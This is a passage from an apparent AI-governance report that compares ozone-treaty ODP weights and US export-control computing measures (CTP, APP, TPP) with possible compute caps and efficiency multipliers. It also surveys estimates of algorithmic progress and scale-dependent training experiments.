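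This is easy to miss when checking the weights one at a time, because the 2014 value for CFC-113 is almost exactly the treaty's, while the value for CFC-12 had changed by then. The swap is also harmful under the other assessments, by 34% on the 1991 figures, 25% on those of 1998, 2002 and 2006, and 30% on those of 2010.

The wrong ratio's effect on the ozone layer depends on which way countries traded. Giving up 125 tonnes of CFC-113 to make 100 tonnes of CFC-12 would have reduced the damage by 28%. The treaty also lets a party replace 100 tonnes of halon-1301 with 333 tonnes of halon-1211. By the 1991 estimates, 16 for halon-1301 and 4 for halon-1211, this swap would have cut depletion by about 17%.

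### The power to revise a weight

The drafters expected the ODP values to change. A footnote to Annex A describes them as estimates that the parties will review and revise periodically. Under Article 2(9), the parties may adjust an ODP on the basis of the treaty's regular scientific assessments. The Secretariat must circulate any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide.

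In the original treaty, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the largest users a lot of influence. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced this condition with two simple majorities, one among developing countries that qualify for delayed controls and one among all other parties. An adjustment binds every party without national ratification, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. An amendment, such as one that adds a new chemical, binds only the countries that ratify it.

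The parties have used this procedure many times to tighten limits, but apparently only once to change a weight. In 1995 they lowered methyl bromide's weight from 0.7 to 0.6, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. This changed no country's obligations because methyl bromide is the only substance in its group.

In the same decision, the parties did lower the limit on what countries could use, by reducing the allowance in the HCFC cap from 3.1% to 2.8% of a country's 1989 CFC consumption. For a country that had consumed 10,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs and 200 of HCFCs, the cap fell from 510 ODP-tonnes to 480.

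No other listed ODP seems to have changed. The parties gave halon-2402 its value of 6.0 in 1989, but the treaty had listed no value for it before. The CFC and halon values listed in 1987 remain the same. The main HCFC values, which entered the treaty in 1992, still equal the best estimates of the 1991 assessment: 0.055 for HCFC-22, 0.02 for HCFC-123 and 0.11 for HCFC-141b. So in 1992 the parties used new estimates for the chemicals they were adding, but left CFC-113 at 0.8 although the same assessment estimated it at 1.07.

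### Why the parties left the other weights alone

OzonAction says the benefit of fixed values is standardisation, because scientific estimates differ by method and year, and countries need one set for their reports. That explains why the treaty needs an official list, but not why the list stayed fixed, since it could have changed every few years.

A better explanation is that new weights would have changed countries' duties after they had made their plans. The country in the earlier example used 80,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113. It met a 50% cut entirely from the first two, which left it at 60,000 ODP-tonnes, exactly on its limit. If the parties had then raised the weight of CFC-113 to 1.07, the country's baseline would have become 133,500 ODP-tonnes and its limit 66,750, but its current level would have been 73,500. It would have been in breach by 6,750 ODP-tonnes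 without having made or imported anything extra. A country that had cut its CFC-113 first would have ended up below its limit after the same revision. Any change in the ratio between two weights helps some countries and hurts others in this way, and a vote under Article 2(9) would have bound even the countries it hurt.

Keeping the records consistent is a weaker reason for keeping the old values where limits are percentages of a baseline, because the Secretariat holds figures in tonnes for each chemical and could recalculate the baselines. It is a stronger reason where an agreement states a fixed number of ODP-tonnes, as developing countries' funding agreements for phasing out HCFCs do. At the treaty's weight of 0.055, an allowance of 100 ODP-tonnes permits about 1,820 tonnes of HCFC-22. If the parties adopted the 2014 value of 0.034, the same allowance would permit about 2,940 tonnes.

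The phase-out also made accurate weights less important, because weights no longer affect what a country may make once its limit reaches zero. The London meeting set a date for ending CFC production, and two years later the parties brought it forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. Developing countries had until 2010. By the time the estimate for CFC-12 fell to 0.73, there was almost no legal production left to swap between CFCs. The gap that scientists found in 1991 came early enough to matter, but only for a few years in industrialised countries. Bringing forward the end date protected the ozone layer more than correcting the weight for CFC-113 could have.

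The weights still help to describe uses of the chemicals that continue outside the treaty's limits. Daniel and colleagues report that factories' use of them as raw material for other chemicals grew by 75% in tonnes between 2009 and 2019 but by only 41% in ODP-tonnes, because use of HCFC-22, which has a low ODP, grew the most. To compare future policies, however, they now calculate the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere year by year and run a two-dimensional model of the ozone layer, instead of adding up ODP-weighted emissions.

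Most proposals for AI would cap computing power at some level above zero, possibly for decades. An error in the ratio between two weights would affect what each country could do for as long as the cap lasted.

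## Export-control rules: earlier weighted measures of computer performance

Governments have weighted computing hardware since 1991 to decide which computers companies may export without a licence. They have used three measures, all of which rate a machine's speed rather than the total work it does. The table shows the weight each measure gives to an operation on shorter numbers, relative to one on 64-bit numbers.

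| Length of the numbers | Composite Theoretical Performance (1991–2006) | Adjusted Peak Performance (from 2006) | Total Processing Performance (from 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 16 bits | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using more bits to represent each number makes a calculation more precise. Many scientific and weapons simulations need 64 bits, while AI developers mostly train models with 16 or fewer. So the right weight for an operation depends on which use a government fears, and the feared use changed between 1991 and 2022.

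### Composite Theoretical Performance

Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) dates from the last years of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. CoCom dissolved in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a larger group of exporting states, succeeded it two years later and kept the measure. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list as it stood in 2001, gives this formula for a single processing unit:

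TP = R × (1/3 + WL ÷ 96)

R is the number of operations per second, in millions, and WL is the word length, or the number of bits in each number. The term in brackets equals 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. The result is in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

For a machine with several units, the exporter counted the fastest in full and the others in part. If the units shared memory, each extra one counted for three-quarters of its performance. With four such units, each completing a billion 64-bit operations a second, the first contributes 1,000 MTOPS and the other three 750 each, for a CTP of 3,250. With 32-bit numbers, the same machine would rate 2,167.

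The discount was steeper for units with separate memories. Units up to the 32nd counted for 0.75, but those beyond the 256th counted for 0.30, and slow connections could reduce these weights further. With fast connections, 1,000 identical units counted as about 353. CTP is therefore a precedent for a weighted total in which quantities do not simply add up. Such a total might suit AI training runs. But governments dropped the discounts in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a US rule, describes them as a needless complication that did nothing for national security.

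The US had to raise its limits often. The basic control level was 260 MTOPS until 1998, then rose to 2,000 and reached 6,500 by 2001. A licence exception let companies export faster machines to some countries, and its limits rose even more quickly. In March 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) allowed civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia to have computers of up to 20,000 MTOPS. The agency raised that limit to 28,000 seven months later (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) and to 190,000 in March 2002 (Bureau of Export Administration, 2002), almost ten times the March 2000 limit. It gave advances in computing as the reason each time.

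Raising the limits could not correct the weights in CTP. Makers of cheap processors had added multimedia instructions that perform many operations on short numbers, and CTP counted those operations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this overstated the scientific ability of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two. CTP also arguably understated the ability of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and mattered more for defence work.

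CTP was also hard to calculate. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) says that exporters sometimes needed proprietary details of a computer's design, and that even with those details experts had trouble agreeing on the value.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States and Japan proposed a replacement in 2005, and Wassenaar's members accepted it unanimously that December. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

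APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, and W is its weight, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the first limit was 0.75 WT. The US rule took effect on 24 April 2006.

The guide calculates a rating for the Cray XT3, a supercomputer built from ordinary AMD Opteron processors. Each processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and completes two operations per cycle, which gives 0.0052 trillion operations a second. With a weight of 0.3, a machine with 1,024 of them has a rating of 0.0052 × 0.3 × 1,024 = 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit. It takes about 480 of these processors to reach the limit, or about 46 of the vector processors in a Cray X1E.

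US officials took the two weights from benchmark tests and typical defence applications, and called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation. Exporters checked whether a processor met a physical definition (at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers of 64 elements each) and applied the weight for its class, so they did not have to run benchmarks themselves. A table of fixed weights for AI training techniques would work the same way, if regulators could define the techniques as precisely.

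The rule on what to add together could matter far more than the weights. If a company connected 1,024 Opteron processors of the same speed by ordinary Ethernet, in 256 four-processor servers, the whole cluster had the APP of one server, 0.00624 WT. The XT3 rated 256 times as much because Cray had designed a special network for it, which made it better at some problems, but hardly 256 times better.

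Part of the reason was that anyone could buy the parts for an ordinary cluster, and Chinese clusters were already among the world's fastest computers. The rating therefore reflected what governments could control as well as what they considered dangerous. Drafters of an AI treaty might similarly be tempted to give low weights to whatever they could not police.

Changing the formula also meant converting every limit written in the old unit. For limits that existed only in US law, officials found a chip whose CTP was close to the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. Using the Intel 386, rated at about 6 MTOPS, they set a new limit of 0.00001 WT.

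Wassenaar's members agreed to raise the main limit in December 2009, and the United States implemented the change in 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. A US law requiring the president to justify each change to Congress 60 days in advance may have caused part of the delay. US regulations, which CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, still require exporters to state APP when they apply for a computer licence.

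### Total Processing Performance and chips built to the limit

APP is of little use for AI chips, because it ignores 16-bit operations. In October 2022 the United States therefore added a measure that it later named Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

NVIDIA's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses the length that gives the highest TPP. Makers often advertise higher speeds for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but those speeds do not count toward TPP.

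The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached 4,800 on this measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. NVIDIA then made a version for China, the A800, with the same arithmetic speed but a slower connection, at 400 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA could legally sell the A800 there, and buyers lost only some speed in moving data between chips.

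A year later the United States dropped connection speed from the test. A chip now fell under the strictest controls if its TPP was at least 4,800, regardless of its connection speed. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new test simpler and more effective, and says it worked on the test extensively with its technical advisory committees.

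The new rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon made with advanced processes. Without this measure, a maker could have divided a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 came under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. A second tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

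NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside the second tier. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9. The H20 has 15% of the TPP of NVIDIA's H100, but it reads its memory about 20% faster. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model generates text, and neither TPP nor density measures it. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and based the requirement on memory and connection speed.

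The limits had some effect, since the H20 is much worse than the H100 for training. But twice in three years a manufacturer reduced the quantity that the rule limited while keeping or improving another quantity that customers valued, and the government then had to rewrite the test. When US officials replaced CTP, they had considered including memory and connection speed but decided against it because such formulas were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

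### The rules in late 2026

A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January also limits memory speed. The United States considers direct exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter meets certain conditions. It reviews licence applications for faster chips with a presumption of denial. The rule lists NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify for case-by-case review. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials may well have set the TPP limit to fit existing products.

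One condition is that the total TPP of a product that a company has exported to China may not exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers. Both totals count the same chip, so the weight cancels out and the rule limits the number of chips. A company that has shipped 100,000 H200s to US customers may export up to 50,000 to China.

A second rule, in force since 19 November, does add up different chips. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The limit equals about 757 H100s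 or 2,400 A100s. Together, 500 H100s and 800 A100s come to 11.9 million TPP, just below the limit.

The rule also closes another way around the chip limits, which was to rent computing power abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026), from another law firm, recounts that in 2009 US officials had decided that export rules did not cover such rentals. Chinese companies could therefore use chips abroad that they could not import. The new rule also counts data centres together if they share work and data as a single system, even through digital links. For APP, by contrast, exporters could count only one server in a group connected by an ordinary network.

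This total is the export-control measure most like ODP-tonnes, but it limits the speed of the hardware rather than the amount of training. Hardware totalling 12,000,000 TPP, running at full speed with 16-bit numbers, performs 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

An earlier US rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have given many countries a quota of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. After protests from industry and allies, the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it.

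### How far the precedent reaches

Export officials can check all these weights against the product. Intel publishes APP values calculated from its own data sheets. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent US laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test samples from each shipment to China to confirm the TPP, memory speed and other specifications.

None of this would work for an efficiency multiplier. The guide to APP requires ratings to be independent of software, even though it acknowledges that better software can double a computer's performance on some tasks. An efficiency multiplier would measure the kind of improvement that APP leaves out, which no laboratory could find by testing a chip. A developer could adopt a training technique that the multiplier did not count without putting anything on the market for officials to inspect.

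States often changed the CTP limits, but this does not show that they could adjust an AI cap as easily. They raised the CTP limits because controlling exports of a type of computer achieved little once it was widely available, and each increase let manufacturers export more products. A cap meant to hold AI capability steady would have to come down as methods improved, and each cut would prohibit something developers had been allowed to do. The weights changed far less often than the limits, and CTP lasted fifteen years although its faults were well known by the end.

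CoCom's members were allies restricting what they sold to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar has a broader membership, including Russia, but its members agreed only on which exports to control, and none of them accepted a limit on its own computers. The United States set the TPP limits on its own. *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that when the United States announced the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against unilateral action. These rules show that governments can agree on how to weight hardware when the restrictions fall mostly on others.

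## Statistical studies: estimating effective compute from published models

Researchers cannot measure an efficiency multiplier by testing a chip, so they estimate it from existing models. They collect each model's performance, training compute and date, fit an equation to these data, and use it to work out how much more compute an older method would have needed to match a newer model.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, and 2021 methods would have needed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same result. The multiplier is 8, and the model's effective compute is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2021 standards. The multiplier would be higher if measured against 2019 methods. The figure for the older method is usually hypothetical, because hardly anyone pays for a large training run with an outdated design just to measure the difference.

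### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), two researchers at OpenAI, avoided this problem in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by choosing a result that an old model had actually reached. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test pictures in ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown counted the operations that later designs needed to match that accuracy, mostly by retraining them from open-source code. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as many operations per pass. At that pace, the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy halved about every 16 months.

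They also gave an early estimate of effective compute. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency had risen 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold. They called the estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper.

Small choices, such as when to stop training, changed the result. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of task made a bigger difference. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain over three years in machine translation.

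The choice of target score also affects the estimate. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that an easy target makes progress look slow, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. It describes a 2022 study in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted one equation to many image classifiers and got a halving time of nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 4 to 25 months.

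### Language models, 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same approach to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), and later papers on AI governance often cite their result. They gathered scores for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them. The scores were perplexities on three standard collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and the other the Penn Treebank. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

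Leaving out some details, they fitted this equation:

loss = A ÷ (N × eᵍᵗ)ᵅ + B ÷ (D × eʰᵗ)ᵝ

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. A, B, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The rates g and h make each parameter and each token count for more over time, so better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more text. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the halving time is ln 2 ÷ (g + h).

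The central estimate was a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which corresponds to g + h = 0.99 a year. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each on models left out of the fit. The ten that predicted best gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" also estimates how much of the drop in perplexity came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms. It uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Scaling accounted for roughly 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40%, depending on which models were compared. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only about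 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

Those shares would not justify a treaty that ignores algorithms. Scaling had the larger share because developers were increasing compute so quickly, about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. If the estimated trend held throughout that period, better methods were equivalent to a further 22,000-fold increase in compute, although Ho and colleagues (2024) warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. A binding cap on compute would stop the scaling, so further progress would have to come mostly from methods and data.

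### What the interval means for a cap

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and the cap stays the same for two years. With a halving time of eight months, that is three halvings, so a developer at the cap has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much effective compute as when the treaty was signed. The table repeats the calculation for the published estimate and both ends of its interval. The last column shows how low the cap would have to be to keep effective compute at its original level.

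| Halving time | Growth in effective compute after two years | Cap that would offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 3.2× | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 8.4 months | 7.2× | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 4.5 months | 40× | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |

The highest figure for growth is about 13 times the lowest. The ozone treaty allows similar uncertainty for some chemicals, such as HCFC-235, whose range spans a factor of 17. But a chemical's range does not widen over time, whereas an error in a rate of progress compounds. After four years without a correction, the highest and lowest AI estimates would differ by a factor of about 160.

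If drafters followed the ozone treaty's rule and assumed the top of the range, they would cut the cap to 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. That would be 13 times lower than necessary if the true halving time were 14.3 months. Assuming the bottom of the range could leave the cap 13 times too high. The interval from the ten best equations is too wide to be useful, since it implies growth of anywhere from 2.6-fold to 65,000-fold in two years.

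These figures can't be used to weight a particular training run, because the equation gives every developer in a given year the same efficiency. A regulator could use them only to schedule reductions in the common cap. The gaps between developers may well be larger than the trend. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, while developers' own techniques produced differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for a given capability. This strengthens the case for weighting each run separately.

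### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly replace perplexity with tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and their central estimates are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and assumed that

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from compute and b stands for the quality of methods and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the training recipe stayed the same while the amount of compute changed. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply it by e raised to the power of 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 6. So the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold each year. The weak point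 is k, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family by itself gives a rate of 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the research group METR's measure of a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. They estimated how much the horizon grows with compute, again from models that share a recipe, and calculated how fast effective compute would have had to grow to explain the historical trend. After removing the growth in actual compute, they attributed the remaining growth, about 3.5× a year, to better methods.

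*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the fastest of these estimates. It tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach various scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of 57×. Rates for single scores ranged from about 2× to 30,000×, and a commenter argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20× a year.

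In February 2026, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. The review also gives a wider interval for the 2024 study, 1.5× to 64× a year, recalculated with updated data.

| Source | Yearly rate | Growth after two years under a fixed cap |
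|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), as first published | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 7.2× (3.2–40×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (1.9–37×) | 12.5× (3.8–1,400×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× (1–50×) | 36× (1–2,500×) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× (2–50×) | 100× (4–2,500×) |
| Scher, overall estimate | 20× (2–200×) | 400× (4–40,000×) |

The first two ranges are 95% confidence intervals, the third covers the results from the three Llama families, and the last two are 80% intervals based on personal judgement.

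Policy papers have taken different numbers from this literature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3× a year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3× to 60×. Over two years, that last range would loosen a fixed compute limit by a factor of 9 to 3,600. *The Closing Window* adds that if progress continued without slowing, developers could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

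### Why the estimates differ

The gap is partly because the studies measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly others can reach a level that some model has already reached. The other studies in the table come closer to measuring how much frontier models gain from better methods. These roughly match Heim and Pilz's access effect and performance effect, respectively. A treaty would need to use the catch-up rate if it is meant to keep today's most dangerous abilities away from small groups, and the frontier rate if it is meant to hold back developers at the cap.

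Catch-up is probably faster because a strong model can help to train weaker ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the training compute. Estimates of a model's compute normally leave out the compute used to train its teacher, so the saving looks like the result of a better method. Under a weighted cap, a country could appear very efficient because a foreign company had trained the teacher. The cap might also slow catch-up by preventing developers from training stronger teachers. The existing data cannot show whether it would, since they come from years when the strongest models kept improving.

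The studies also treat post-training differently. The 2024 study covers only pre-training. The later ones use the scores of finished models, which reflect reasoning training and other post-training, but most of their compute figures cover only pre-training. Improvements from extra post-training compute therefore count as efficiency gains. Scher thinks the omission makes little difference, because post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in the data. Grok 4 is an exception, and such exceptions will matter more if post-training keeps growing. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is compute shifted from training to use.

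The choice of test can change the estimated rate even within one dataset. When Ho and colleagues (2024) checked their result by comparing models of similar perplexity, the halving time was 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, and 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2. Newer benchmarks also bias the estimate. Scher's index gives a lot of weight to tool use, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023, so older models look weak on it. Developers may also tune new models to do well on well-known tests, which would make progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

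Some of the agreement is also weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, lists three sources that put the halving time at six to eight months. One is the 2024 study, and another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third, *The Price of Progress* (2025), infers a rate of about 3× a year from the falling price of running models rather than from the compute needed to train them.

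### What past models cannot show

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these estimates to economists' measure of productivity, the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. They likewise include any improvement that compute does not explain. Some of it comes from better algorithms, but some comes from cleaner training text, distillation and changes in how researchers run the tests. By a rough calculation in the 2024 study, the drop in loss from the trend towards letting models read longer passages at once was 10 to 60% of the drop from all algorithmic progress.

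Better data may account for most of the remainder. Epoch AI notes that at 10× a year, efficiency would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though their designs are not very different. A table of weights for training techniques would omit gains from data, and to include them an auditor would have to examine the training data.

The effects of compute and time are also hard to separate, because newer models were usually larger. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a related problem: laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If laboratories with better methods use less data because they need less to compete, data will look less useful than it is, and the equation will attribute too much of the improvement to time. If they use more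 data instead, the error goes the other way.

In controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed, β in the equation above is about 0.37, but the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. Whitfill calculates that the study may therefore have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and calls this a first-pass estimate. The 2024 study suggests a different explanation for its low estimate. About 80% of its models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which two published scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes, so the data gave little basis for choosing between them. If the whole rate were nine times too high, the halving time would be over six years, and a fixed cap would loosen by only about 25% in two years instead of sevenfold.

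Most of these equations also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contradict.

Developers' secrecy about training compute makes these problems worse. Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1, an important early reasoning model, because he had no good estimate of its compute. With so few models to compare, a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise about 240 million-fold in a year. More likely, xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute for the performance it got.

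As a remedy, Whitfill proposes experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves. If that isn't possible, they could look for an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories used without changing their methods.

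## Training experiments: whether an efficiency multiplier is constant

A tonne of CFC-12 counts as one ODP-tonne whether a country makes ten tonnes a year or ten thousand. An efficiency multiplier would be as simple to use if a better training method saved the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Researchers can test this by training models with and without the method at several compute budgets. A group at MIT did this and found that the switch to transformers, the biggest improvement of the past decade, probably saves a far larger proportion in large runs than in small ones.

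### Removing one improvement at a time

Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues published the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in November 2025 and have since revised several of its figures. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one component at a time with an older one, retuned the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the models could reach. Each run used roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP.

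| Newer component | Older component | Gain from the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (a function inside each layer) | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Rescaling values before each attention step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm (a simpler way of rescaling) | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two earlier schedules | under 1.05× |
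| AdamW (a rule for updating parameters) | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |

The group took estimates for three other improvements from earlier papers: about 3× for better training text, 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and at most 2× for mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

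The gains did not multiply when techniques were combined. The group also built a "retro" transformer with four old components at once. Multiplying the separate gains gave an expected difference of 3.55×, but the fitted curves showed only 1.33×. Comparing individual runs gave 2.7×, so even in this small experiment the result is uncertain by about a factor of two. A treaty that gave each technique its own weight and multiplied the weights together could overcount a modern model's compute nearly threefold.

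### Two curves with different slopes

Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. Gundlach's group trained LSTMs and transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each budget:

loss = 1.9 + A ÷ Cᵅ

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For the modern transformer, A is 86.2 and α is 0.093, compared with 39.7 and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's higher α means its loss falls faster as compute grows.

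These figures are enough to calculate a weight for the transformer, with the LSTM as the reference. Let T be the transformer's compute and L the compute an LSTM would need for the same loss. Then 86.2 ÷ T^0.093 = 39.7 ÷ L^0.067, and solving for the ratio gives

weight = L ÷ T ≈ 0.0000094 × T^0.388

A transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP performs as well as an LSTM trained with about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so its weight is 15. With 10²² FLOP, it matches an LSTM trained with 3.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its weight is 3,250. The weight rises about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute, although the method has not changed.

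The multiplier also depends on which architecture's compute budget is fixed. The second column of figures below takes an LSTM with the given budget and shows how much less compute a transformer would need to match it.

| Fixed budget | Weight if the transformer has this budget | Weight if the LSTM has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 15 | 7 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3,250 | 340 |

A treaty would need the first of these, because it would weight the compute that developers actually used. The paper's formal definition starts from the older method's budget, so drafters who copied that definition would get a weight almost ten times too low for a run of 10²² FLOP.

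The other large scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. A 2020 rule, known as Kaplan scaling, put most of any extra compute into the model, while the 2022 Chinchilla rule divides it roughly equally. By the paper's formula, which is derived from a published scaling law, the saving is about 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.07× at 10¹⁸, 3.4× at 10²² and 46× at 10²⁵. A regulator who tested the Chinchilla rule at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have concluded that it saved little compute.

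Gundlach and colleagues combined the experiments with these other estimates and put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360× for the largest training runs of 2023. This is the product of 352× from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, 3.7× from Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6× from everything else. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be only about 20×.

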